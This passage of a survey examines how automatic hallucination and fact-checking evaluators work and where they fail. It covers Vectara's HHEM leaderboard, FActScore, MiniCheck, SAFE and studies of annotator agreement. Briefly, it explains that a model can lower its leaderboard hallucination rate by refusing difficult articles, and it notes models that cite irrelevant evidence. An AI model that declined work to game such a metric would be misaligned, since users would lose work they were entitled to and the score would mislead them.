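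The comparison also included TofuEval, a collection of summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and public meetings (MeetingBank), whose errors include subtle shifts in meaning and opinions presented as facts. The balanced accuracies were:

| Source texts | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, under 4,608 characters | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Interviews, longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Meetings, under 4,608 characters | 63.4% | 77.9% |
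| Meetings, longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open model caught 52.6% of hallucinations with shorter interviews but 32.8% with longer ones. Vectara attributes this drop to the underlying T5 model, which was trained mostly on short texts. But length is only part of the explanation, because with longer meetings the open model's share rose from 34.5% to 66.8%, and HHEM-2.3 improved too. Vectara calls the open model's improvement surprising and does not explain it, though the longer meetings may have contained errors that were easier to find.

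Each length group had at least 1,000 samples, more than the 900 RAGTruth summaries in the earlier test, so Vectara apparently also used other parts of RAGTruth. The open model was trained on some of that material and still did badly. Vectara has not disclosed whether 2.3 was also trained on it. If it was, its RAGTruth results would be inflated.

Because the two models differ so much, a result for one is weak evidence about the other. Researchers who download HHEM are testing 2.1-Open, so a poor result in their studies does not show that the commercial model is equally poor. Developers who download the free model also cannot expect the accuracy that Vectara reports for 2.3. Researchers outside the company can test 2.3 only through Vectara's service.

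### How the leaderboard works

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard uses HHEM to compare language models on one task, summarizing a fixed set of articles. Vectara sends each article to a language model with the same prompt, which tells the model to use only information from the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary within 20% of the original length. HHEM then scores every summary against its article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

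hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 / articles summarized

answer rate = articles summarized / all articles

Suppose a model summarizes 7,500 of 7,731 articles and 600 of its summaries score below 0.5. Its hallucination rate is 8.0% and its answer rate is 97.0%.

As with FActScore, refusals don't count, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. If a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10, its rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, and its answer rate is still 95%. When Vectara announced the current leaderboard, it charted only models with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this effect but does not remove it. The first leaderboard was stricter and counted only documents that every model had summarized.

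Counting scores below 0.5 also discards information. If 100 summaries all scored 0.8, the leaderboard would show a hallucination rate of 0%, even though about 20 of them would contain a hallucination if the scores were calibrated.

### From 1,000 articles to 7,700

The first leaderboard, from November 2023, used about 1,000 documents, many of them news articles. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives results for 11 models, including these five:

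| Model | Hallucination rate | Average summary | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 81 words | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 120 words | 99.6% |
| Cohere | 8.5% | 60 words | 99.8% |
| Google PaLM | 12.1% | 36 words | 92.4% |
| Google PaLM-Chat | 27.2% | 221 words | 88.8% |

One passage reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man. PaLM's summary described the plants as cannabis worth an estimated £100,000. Many readers would also guess that the plants were cannabis, but the passage contains no basis for the price.

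Over the next two years, the best models' rates became so similar that the ranking hardly separated them, so Vectara replaced the articles in late 2025. The new set has 3,792 articles that the company considers simple, such as a personal essay about panic attacks, and 3,939 that it considers complex, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. The subjects include law, medicine, finance and sports. The longest articles have 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Half of the old articles had fewer than about 217 words.

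The larger set makes the rates more precise. If a model's true rate is 10%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of articles is about 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.7 points with 7,731. This margin does not include HHEM's own mistakes. If HHEM tends to err in one direction, adding more articles will not remove that bias.

The new articles are private. Vectara had published the original documents and summaries, so developers could have trained their models on them. Keeping the new articles private prevents this, but it also means outsiders can't read the rejected summaries and judge whether HHEM was right.

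Vectara also changed the checker, using version 1.0 for the first ranking and switching to 2.1 in 2024. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that the leaderboard ran on 2.1-Open in 2025, and Vectara later named 2.3 as the checker. GPT-4's 3.0% from 2023 is not comparable with a rate from the current leaderboard because the articles, the prompt and the checker are all different.

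There is also little evidence about how well HHEM handles the longest new articles. When Vectara compared HHEM 2.3 with the open model, it put everything longer than 4,608 characters (about 750 words) in one group. It published no separate results for sources close to 24,000 words.

### Recent rates

When the new leaderboard opened, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

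A year later, newer models still did not consistently do better. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, a paper about a different checker, cite these rates from the leaderboard of October 22, 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% |
| Newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | 6.5% to 19.2% |

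GPT-4.1 had a lower rate than the newest model from any of the four companies. The 5.1-point gap between the two Gemini models is much too large to be due to chance in which articles Vectara chose. Gemini 4 Argon may really add more unsupported content, but it may also write longer summaries or write in a style that HHEM is more likely to reject by mistake. We can't tell from the rates alone which of these explains the gap.

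### One verdict for a long summary

A summary counts as one hallucination whether it has one unsupported detail or ten. On the first leaderboard, PaLM-Chat was given a single sentence describing Veeru Devgan as a Bollywood stunt choreographer and film director. It repeated the sentence and added four more about his family, career and films, with several errors. The leaderboard counts this summary the same as PaLM's sentence about the cannabis plants.

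Longer summaries are more likely to contain a hallucination. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing one, 5.9% of three-sentence summaries will have at least one, compared with 33% of twenty-sentence summaries. This matters because the leaderboard allows 40 words for a 200-word article but 4,800 words for a 24,000-word one. The higher hallucination rates for long articles could therefore come partly from longer summaries, even if the models make no more errors per sentence.

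Summary length can change which model looks better. PaLM-Chat had a hallucination rate of 27.2% with summaries averaging 221 words, while PaLM had a rate of 12.1% with summaries averaging 36 words. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, PaLM-Chat's rate over 36 words would be about 5%, less than half of PaLM's. This estimate is rough because errors tend to occur together, but the effect of length makes it worth checking the average summary length, which Vectara publishes next to the hallucination rate. A user who needs a short summary might reasonably choose a different model than a user who needs a detailed report.

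A model can also score well by copying a few sentences from the article, because it will then rarely hallucinate, even if it leaves out everything important. The 20% rule stops a model from copying the whole article, but HHEM does not measure whether a summary is useful.

A single score also doesn't show where the problem is. An application could split the response and run HHEM on each part, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tests how this affects accuracy. Llama 3.3 split the summaries into claims, which HHEM-2.1-Open then checked. The balanced accuracies were:

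| Collection | Whole summary | Split into claims |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, newest summaries | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| TofuEval, meetings | 69.4% | 60.9% |

Splitting helped on RAGTruth and hurt on the other two collections. It also helped on a fourth, FaithBench, which consists of article summaries on which checkers often disagreed. A developer who wants to highlight doubtful sentences for users may lose some accuracy by splitting, and should test the split version on the kind of text the application produces.

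## What the checkers miss when the evidence is incomplete or wrong

In Vectara's *Boyhood* example, the source passage gives the years of filming and describes a boy named Mason who grows up in Texas with divorced parents. The summary repeats the part about Mason, but first credits Richard Linklater as director, and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. The passage names no director or writer. In fact, Linklater directed the film and wrote it alone, so two of the three added credits are true and one is false:

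| Fact in the summary | True | Supported by the passage | Supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linklater directed the film | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linklater wrote it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vanessa Taylor co-wrote it | No | No | No |
| It is a coming-of-age film | Yes | Yes, by inference | Yes |
| Mason grows up in Texas with divorced parents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If FActScore judged all five facts correctly, it would give the summary 40% with the passage as its source and 80% with Wikipedia. MiniCheck would reject the first sentence and accept the second with either source. HHEM would give the whole summary a low score with either source, because neither supports Taylor's credit. If the summary left out her name, MiniCheck would accept the first sentence and HHEM would accept the whole summary with Wikipedia as the source, but not with the passage.

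HHEM 2.1 gave the summary a score of 0.26, down from 0.98 in version 1.0. The lower score is right when the passage is the source, because the passage names no director or writer, but a summary with only the true credits should also score low for that reason. Vectara gives only this reason and doesn't mention that Taylor's credit is wrong.

Truth and support can combine in four ways:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
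|---|---|---|
| True | Mason grows up in Texas | Linklater directed *Boyhood* |
| False | The capital of France is Berlin, checked against a text that says so | Vanessa Taylor co-wrote *Boyhood* |

All three tools try to judge whether the evidence supports a claim. They can't tell whether the claim is true, so a "supported" verdict is a reliable sign of truth only when the evidence is reliable.

### True facts that are not on the page

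Min and colleagues took 30 facts that ChatGPT had stated about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was on Google Books. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about people. But with a sample of 30, the true share of such facts that have support elsewhere could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

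These gaps matter most where scores are lowest. If Wikipedia supports 20 of 100 facts about an obscure person and 10% of the other 80 are true, then 28% of the facts are true but the score is 20%.

The FActScore program searches only the Wikipedia page about the person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore rejected the fact that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. Human annotators can make the same mistake. In the FActScore study, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported, because only the newspaper's page mentions it.

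### Why absence is hard to establish

Even if the right page contains the answer, the search may not retrieve it. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with passages, their most accurate checker of single facts:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages held no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distracted ChatGPT from the right one | 17% |
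| The fact was unclear without its context | 7% |
| ChatGPT misjudged the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

One passage can be enough to support a claim, but ruling out support requires reading the whole page. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films. The annotators rejected this after reading both pages and finding that hers doesn't mention the film and the film's doesn't mention her. The program sees only five passages. If a page has 40 and those five don't mention the film, the other 35 might still mention it.

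Rejecting a claim because the page doesn't mention it also assumes that the page would mention it if it were true. This is reasonable for an actor's well-known films, but much less so for PerplexityAI's claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which the annotators also rejected because his page didn't mention it.

A checker that rejects every fact missing from the retrieved passages would reject supported facts whenever the search missed the right passage. ChatGPT mostly made the opposite mistake and accepted facts that Wikipedia did not support.

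### People who share a name

A search can also find evidence about the wrong person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a biography by Llama 2 in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the date of death belongs to another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, although no such man existed.

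The paper's variant, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. If six facts in a group of ten match the swimmer's page and four match only the other Hanley's page, the score is 60%. A biography that clearly presents two different men forms two groups and loses no points.

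To test this, the researchers collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. Language models wrote biographies from five retrieved passages, which were often about different people. Annotators then scored 100 biographies by each of three models:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
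| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

Llama 2 beats Tulu on FActScore but loses on D-FActScore, because it was good at copying sentences from the passages while Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. The automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the models correctly, but its scores are 4 to 8 points too high, so it probably misses some of the mix-ups it was built to catch. The gaps would be smaller for an ordinary list of names, since the names tested were chosen for being ambiguous.

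The original FActScore program searches only one page, which gives it some protection against mixing up two people named Dick Hanley, provided that someone has picked the right page. MiniCheck has no such protection if it receives both pages, since it could accept the birth date from one and the date of death from the other.

D-FActScore doesn't catch false connections between true facts. The paper's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts pass when checked separately, so a checker that checks the whole sentence has a better chance of detecting the false connection.

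### Outdated and contradictory sources

FActScore's default copy of Wikipedia dates from April 2023, so it doesn't support correct statements about later events, and statements that have since become false can still pass. Using a newer copy solves this but makes scores harder to compare with older ones.

The definition of FActScore also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues found an exception in Wikipedia's coverage of Sajid Nadiadwala, the director of the film *Kick*. A table listed one award for his debut, while a sentence elsewhere mentioned several and cited a news article that didn't support this. PerplexityAI repeated the sentence, so its claim was false but supported by Wikipedia, like the claim about Berlin.

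In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues estimated how common such contradictions are. They drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia, used an AI system to search for conflicting statements, and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3% of the facts. The true rate is probably higher, because the system can miss some contradictions.

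They also examined FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. For 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported, a different article would have justified the opposite label. One such claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another page dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

Contradictions are a particular problem for MiniCheck's way of combining documents. If one page supports a claim and scores 0.95 while another contradicts it and scores 0.02, MiniCheck returns 0.95, with no sign of the conflict. A 3% error rate in the source has a small effect on a FActScore compared with the estimator's own errors, but it matters more to someone checking a single date.

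The best source also depends on the subject. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which PubMed, a database of medical research, was best for specialized medical claims and Wikipedia was better for everyday health questions. Its own method combines evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed and Google, including evidence against the claim.

### Searching the web instead

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. It splits a response into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. By default, it runs five searches per fact and keeps the top three results from each. A language model then judges whether the results support the fact.

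According to VentureBeat, SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, and the researchers described its performance as "superhuman". SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%) if it and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed. That is a best case, since they could also agree on a wrong answer.

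The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker. This is a little harsh, since the labels came from freelance fact-checkers who were paid $15 to $25 an hour for the FActScore study. A more serious problem is that these annotators had to judge support by Wikipedia, while SAFE could use the whole web. If Wikipedia didn't mention a true fact, the annotator could be right to label it "unsupported" and SAFE could be right to accept it. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore reflect better evidence rather than better judgment.

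Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting three annotators use the whole internet. The annotators judged 786 facts from 18 biographies written by three language models, and the majority decided each label. The researchers also tested their own method, BAFE, which checks a fact against a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page doesn't support it.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
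|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's 70% agreement depends partly on what Wikipedia covers, because a true fact that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a disagreement even if FActScore applied its own definition correctly. Still, users who want to know whether an answer is true can expect many wrong verdicts when it is checked against a single page.

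SAFE searched more than BAFE but was not the best method. When it checked whether the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, its searches kept returning the same snippet, which listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before the words "Academy Awards". SAFE read this as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected a true fact. BAFE's single search kept more results and their titles, and one of them gave the right number. However, BAFE gives only rejected facts a second check, so a fact that it wrongly accepts from Wikipedia stays accepted.

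Changing the source has less effect on totals for whole responses. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE, the correlation with the original results was 0.93 for the number of supported facts and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The lower correlation makes sense, since a fact can count as unsupported just because the source doesn't mention it.

### Changing the evidence but not the claims

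Comparisons between datasets change the claims and the evidence together. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, kept the claims and the model fixed and changed only the collection that the model could search. They used 193 claims from two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. The small collections held about 50 passages each, chosen because they contained the annotators' evidence. The full one held 20.8 million passages. The model, with 9 billion parameters, could label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives the number of correct verdicts:

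| Claims | Small collection | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, with evidence (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, with evidence (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

Almost all of the loss came from claims that the annotators had labeled as lacking enough information. For most of these, the small collection held nothing on the subject, so the right answer was easy. Full Wikipedia does have pages on the same subjects, and the model usually treated related text as supporting or refuting the claim. Some of its verdicts may be defensible, because the annotators can't have read all of Wikipedia. The loss would also be smaller for a checker with two labels, because a "refuted" verdict on these claims would count as a correct rejection.

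On 100 real-world claims from a third dataset, AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. The evidence there also changed from annotators' written answers to archived web pages, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole drop. An agent that chose its own searches made about 8 to 11 model calls per claim with the full collections but didn't clearly improve results on any of the three datasets.

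The model also gave wrong verdicts when it had the evidence. With the small collections, it made 62 errors on claims that had evidence, and in 56 of these it had received all of that evidence. One claim was that Labor Day could not honor workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning was correct that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported".

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed evidence instead of adding it. A language model judges a claim and cites the sentences it relied on. The program deletes those sentences and asks again, for several rounds. One measure of dependence on the evidence is

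immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / accuracy before)

A model that relied only on the cited sentences would switch to "not enough information", and its sensitivity would be close to 1. If accuracy falls only from 80% to 60%, sensitivity is 0.25. Deng and colleagues found that general language models often kept their verdicts, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence instead. They concluded that the models relied more on memory than on the evidence.

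Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because the remaining text can still support a claim, as it often did in MiniCheck's shortened articles. Deng and colleagues propose a remedy similar to MiniCheck's training. They train a model on each claim both with and without the evidence, and teach it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is missing.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), a model judges a claim first from memory, then with invented evidence that contradicts a true claim or supports a false one. HHEM should follow the invented evidence, because its task is to compare a response with its source, but a checker meant to find the truth should reject it.

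*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit's AI search feature, which answers questions from users' comments. The researchers used MiniCheck and a language model judge to check 2,000 claims against several levels of evidence, from the comments quoted in the answer to those the system had retrieved but not shown. MiniCheck found no support at any level for 28.8% of the claims, compared with 11.0% for the language model. Both rejected the same 8.7%.

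Agreement between the two checkers also depended on the evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.42 for the quoted comments but only 0.09 for the comments that users never saw. The researchers treated neither as authoritative and focused on the claims where they agreed.

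## How consistently people judge whether a claim is supported

Wrong human labels can distort a checker's score by a large amount. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are really supported and 20 are not, and the annotators mislabel 5% of each group, which is four supported claims and one unsupported claim. Then 77 claims are labeled "supported" and 23 "unsupported". A checker that makes no mistakes will accept 76 of the 77 but reject only 19 of the 23, so its balanced accuracy will be 90.7%.

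Researchers have two or more people label the same claims and measure how often they agree, because they can't count wrong labels without having the right ones for comparison. Frequent disagreement shows that many labels depend on who did the labeling, but agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since two people can make the same mistake.

### Three measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of claims to which two annotators give the same label. It can look high for a trivial reason: if both accept almost everything, they will agree most of the time even if they never read the evidence. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

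kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave out the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here are two sets of 100 claims with the same raw agreement:

| | Mostly supported claims | Evenly divided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators accept | 88 | 45 |
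| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
| Only one accepts | 10 (5 each) | 10 (5 each) |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each annotator accepts 93 claims, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%. Kappa is low because the annotators rarely agree about which claims to reject. Of the 12 claims that at least one of them rejects, both reject only two.

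Kappa can also understate agreement. It is 0 whenever one annotator gives every claim the same label and the other doesn't. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people check scientific claims, two annotators agreed on 16 of 17 claims (94%) about the Bhagavad Gita, but kappa was 0. It is therefore best to report both percentage agreement and kappa, as Abu Ahmad and colleagues did.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two annotators, or when some skip items. With two annotators and many claims, it is close to kappa. For the mostly supported claims in the table, alpha is 0.24.

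### Why FActScore's annotators disagreed

Min and colleagues assigned two freelancers to 10% of their data. The two gave the same label to 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's text, 90% of those in ChatGPT's and 88% of those in PerplexityAI's, or about 91% overall. The paper doesn't report kappa, but these rates and the overall share of each label imply values of roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which are high.

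Min and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | 21% | Gerhard Fischer is an inventor |
| Subjective statement | 21% | Chadwick Boseman became an African American pioneer |
| Likely, but not stated directly | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach has "since" become a member of the England Test team |
| Depends on how strict one is | 11% | A building was the first in Edmonton with a LEED certificate; Wikipedia calls it the first project there with LEED Gold status |
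| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | The start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | Leach is a left-handed batsman, which only the England team's page mentions |

Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his page includes the word "inventor", and he patented a metal detector, but according to the same article, Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about forty years earlier.

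The first four causes, which account for about 70% of the disagreements, involve debatable cases like this one. Since the annotators disagreed on about 9% of the facts, they disagreed on roughly 6% of all facts because the answer was debatable and on 2% because of a plain mistake. More careful annotators could eliminate the mistakes but not the debatable cases. The true share of debatable facts is probably higher than 6%, because two annotators will sometimes give the same answer on a debatable fact.

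### Lower agreement in newer studies

Agreement on biographies can also be lower. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from the paper's FActScore data and agreed on only 73.0%. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual annotator. That seems fair, although 200 claims are too few to show that it does better.

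If the students were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 73% agreement means that each was right about 84% of the time. A perfect checker would then agree with either student on about 84% of the claims, only 7 points more than the model's 77%. Chen and colleagues don't report kappa, which would be 0.46 if each student accepted half of the claims and 0.16 if each accepted 80%.

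The gap between 73% and FActScore's 91% may come from the annotators, since Min and colleagues' fact-checkers had to pass a two-hour test. The claims also differed, because people had edited FActScore's atomic facts, while Chen and colleagues used a language model to split the text.

Agreement was also low on scientific claims. Abu Ahmad and colleagues recruited two annotators for each of five fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. They judged 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, deciding first whether a claim was worth checking scientifically and then whether the evidence supported it. On the first question, they agreed on 77% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.29. The results for the second were:

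| Field | Raw agreement on support | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 85% | 0.57 |
| Engineering | 72% | 0.39 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 61% | 0.28 |
| Social and behavioral sciences | 69% | 0.19 |
| Arts and humanities | 73% | 0.06 |
| All fields | 72% | 0.30 |

Raw agreement was slightly higher in the arts and humanities than in engineering, but measured by kappa, it was barely better than chance. These figures also leave out about a third of the claims, because they cover only those that both annotators considered worth checking.

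Some of the disagreement was systematic. The two annotators agreed on only 3 of 20 claims about video diffusion models (kappa 0.01). These two figures are possible together only if one annotator accepted nearly all the claims and the other rejected nearly all of them, so they must have applied very different standards.

Experts had similar trouble agreeing on news claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Alpha was 0.39. The experts' explanations of their verdicts showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could agree on which governments had said so and still disagree on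 whether they amounted to "most states".

A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the study's AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Because the review covered only this kind of disagreement, it could only improve the judge's record, but it shows that many of the judge's apparent errors were not clear errors.

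### Why some claims are easier to agree on

Most statements in a biography, such as a birthplace or a film role, are easy to check against the person's Wikipedia page. Scientific and political claims more often contain words with no fixed meaning. Annotators disagreed about whether some claims were worth checking, including "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which doesn't specify what the coatings are superior to.

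Clear rules and known answers also help. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, report a kappa of 0.81 for 300 answers to quiz-like questions. The annotators had reference answers and a rule to count an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked 17 models' answers against verified answers and evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98. Wilde and colleagues' experts, who had a detailed flowchart for judging political neutrality, agreed much better about whether an answer was neutral (alpha 0.72) than about whether a claim was true.

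The rules differ between studies. Chen and colleagues told their model to label ambiguous claims false, while Wilde and colleagues told their experts to label them true. Valjakka and colleagues accepted true statements that weren't in the reference answer, which a checker like HHEM should reject. They also found that language models usually agreed better with the annotators when the prompt contained the annotators' rule than when it contained a stricter one that required the reference to support everything. A checker can therefore score badly on a dataset just because the annotators followed a different rule.

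### When annotators and checkers see the same evidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also compared their annotators with two automatic checkers:

| Checker | Raw agreement with annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore agrees with the expert annotators almost as well as they agree with each other (a kappa of 0.30), but this may be partly because the annotators relied mainly on the Google snippets that VeriScore had retrieved for each claim. OpenFActScore used a survey article on the subject, which the annotators also had but used less.

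If a search misses the right page, the checker and the annotator may both reject a true claim, and their shared mistake counts as agreement. The snippet about *City of God* that led SAFE to the wrong verdict could also have misled a person who saw nothing else. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore warn that VeriScore's higher agreement may not mean it is the better checker. A fairer test lets annotators find their own evidence, as Zhao and colleagues did by letting theirs search the whole internet.

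Shared evidence is less of a problem for MiniCheck and HHEM, which check whether a particular document supports a claim. The checker and the annotator should read the same document, because the verdict is about that document.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in benchmarks

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes an audit of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, 11 of which are also in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every claim, and at least one disagreed with the human label on 40% of them. Another language model then looked for gaps and faulty logic in the written reasoning behind these verdicts. That left 344 claims for which the reasoning seemed sound. Two researchers examined each of these claims together with the reasoning, which took about four minutes per claim. They agreed on only 52.4% at first and went through many of the disagreements again to correct their own slips. The final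 results were:

| Finding | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The language model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not examined by hand | 1,405 | 80.3% |

Only a fifth of the 344 apparent errors were clearly errors by the model. The causes of ambiguity resemble those in FActScore. In 38% of the ambiguous cases, the document was incomplete or only implied the answer. In 30%, the wording had more than one meaning, and in 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Yes-or-no labels can't represent such cases, unlike FaithBench's graded labels.

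The researchers warn against applying the total of 16% to the full datasets, because they had already used a language model to remove vague claims and selected equal numbers of supported and unsupported ones. They would also have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with. But reading a persuasive argument for the model's verdict may have made them too willing to overturn a label.

Relabeling mostly reduced the number of unsupported claims. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 and supported claims rose from 47 to 62. The original annotators may have been too strict, but the method was also better at finding overly strict labels than overly lenient ones, because the four models labeled at least three-quarters of the ambiguous claims as supported.

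Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of checkers. The table gives macro F1, the mean of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones, with each checker's rank in brackets:

| Checker | Original labels | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
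| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth because its score rose by 7.8 points, while the scores of the three models that overtook it rose by 12 or more. It lost an advantage when the ambiguous claims were removed, because on those claims it had matched the original labels better than any other checker, with a macro F1 of 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1.

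Part of this change may come from how the researchers chose the claims. They examined a label only if a general language model had generated an argument against it, and similar models probably tend to disagree with the same labels. This would explain why o1 scored far below chance on the ambiguous claims. The researchers excluded from the ranking the four models used to select the claims, but o1 is closely related to one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini. They never searched specifically for wrong labels where MiniCheck's answer was correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with either set of labels, but the order of the next four checkers depends on which set is used.

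## How checkers compare on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with MiniCheck, is made up of eleven of the datasets in that audit. Each example has a document, a claim, and a human label of supported or unsupported.

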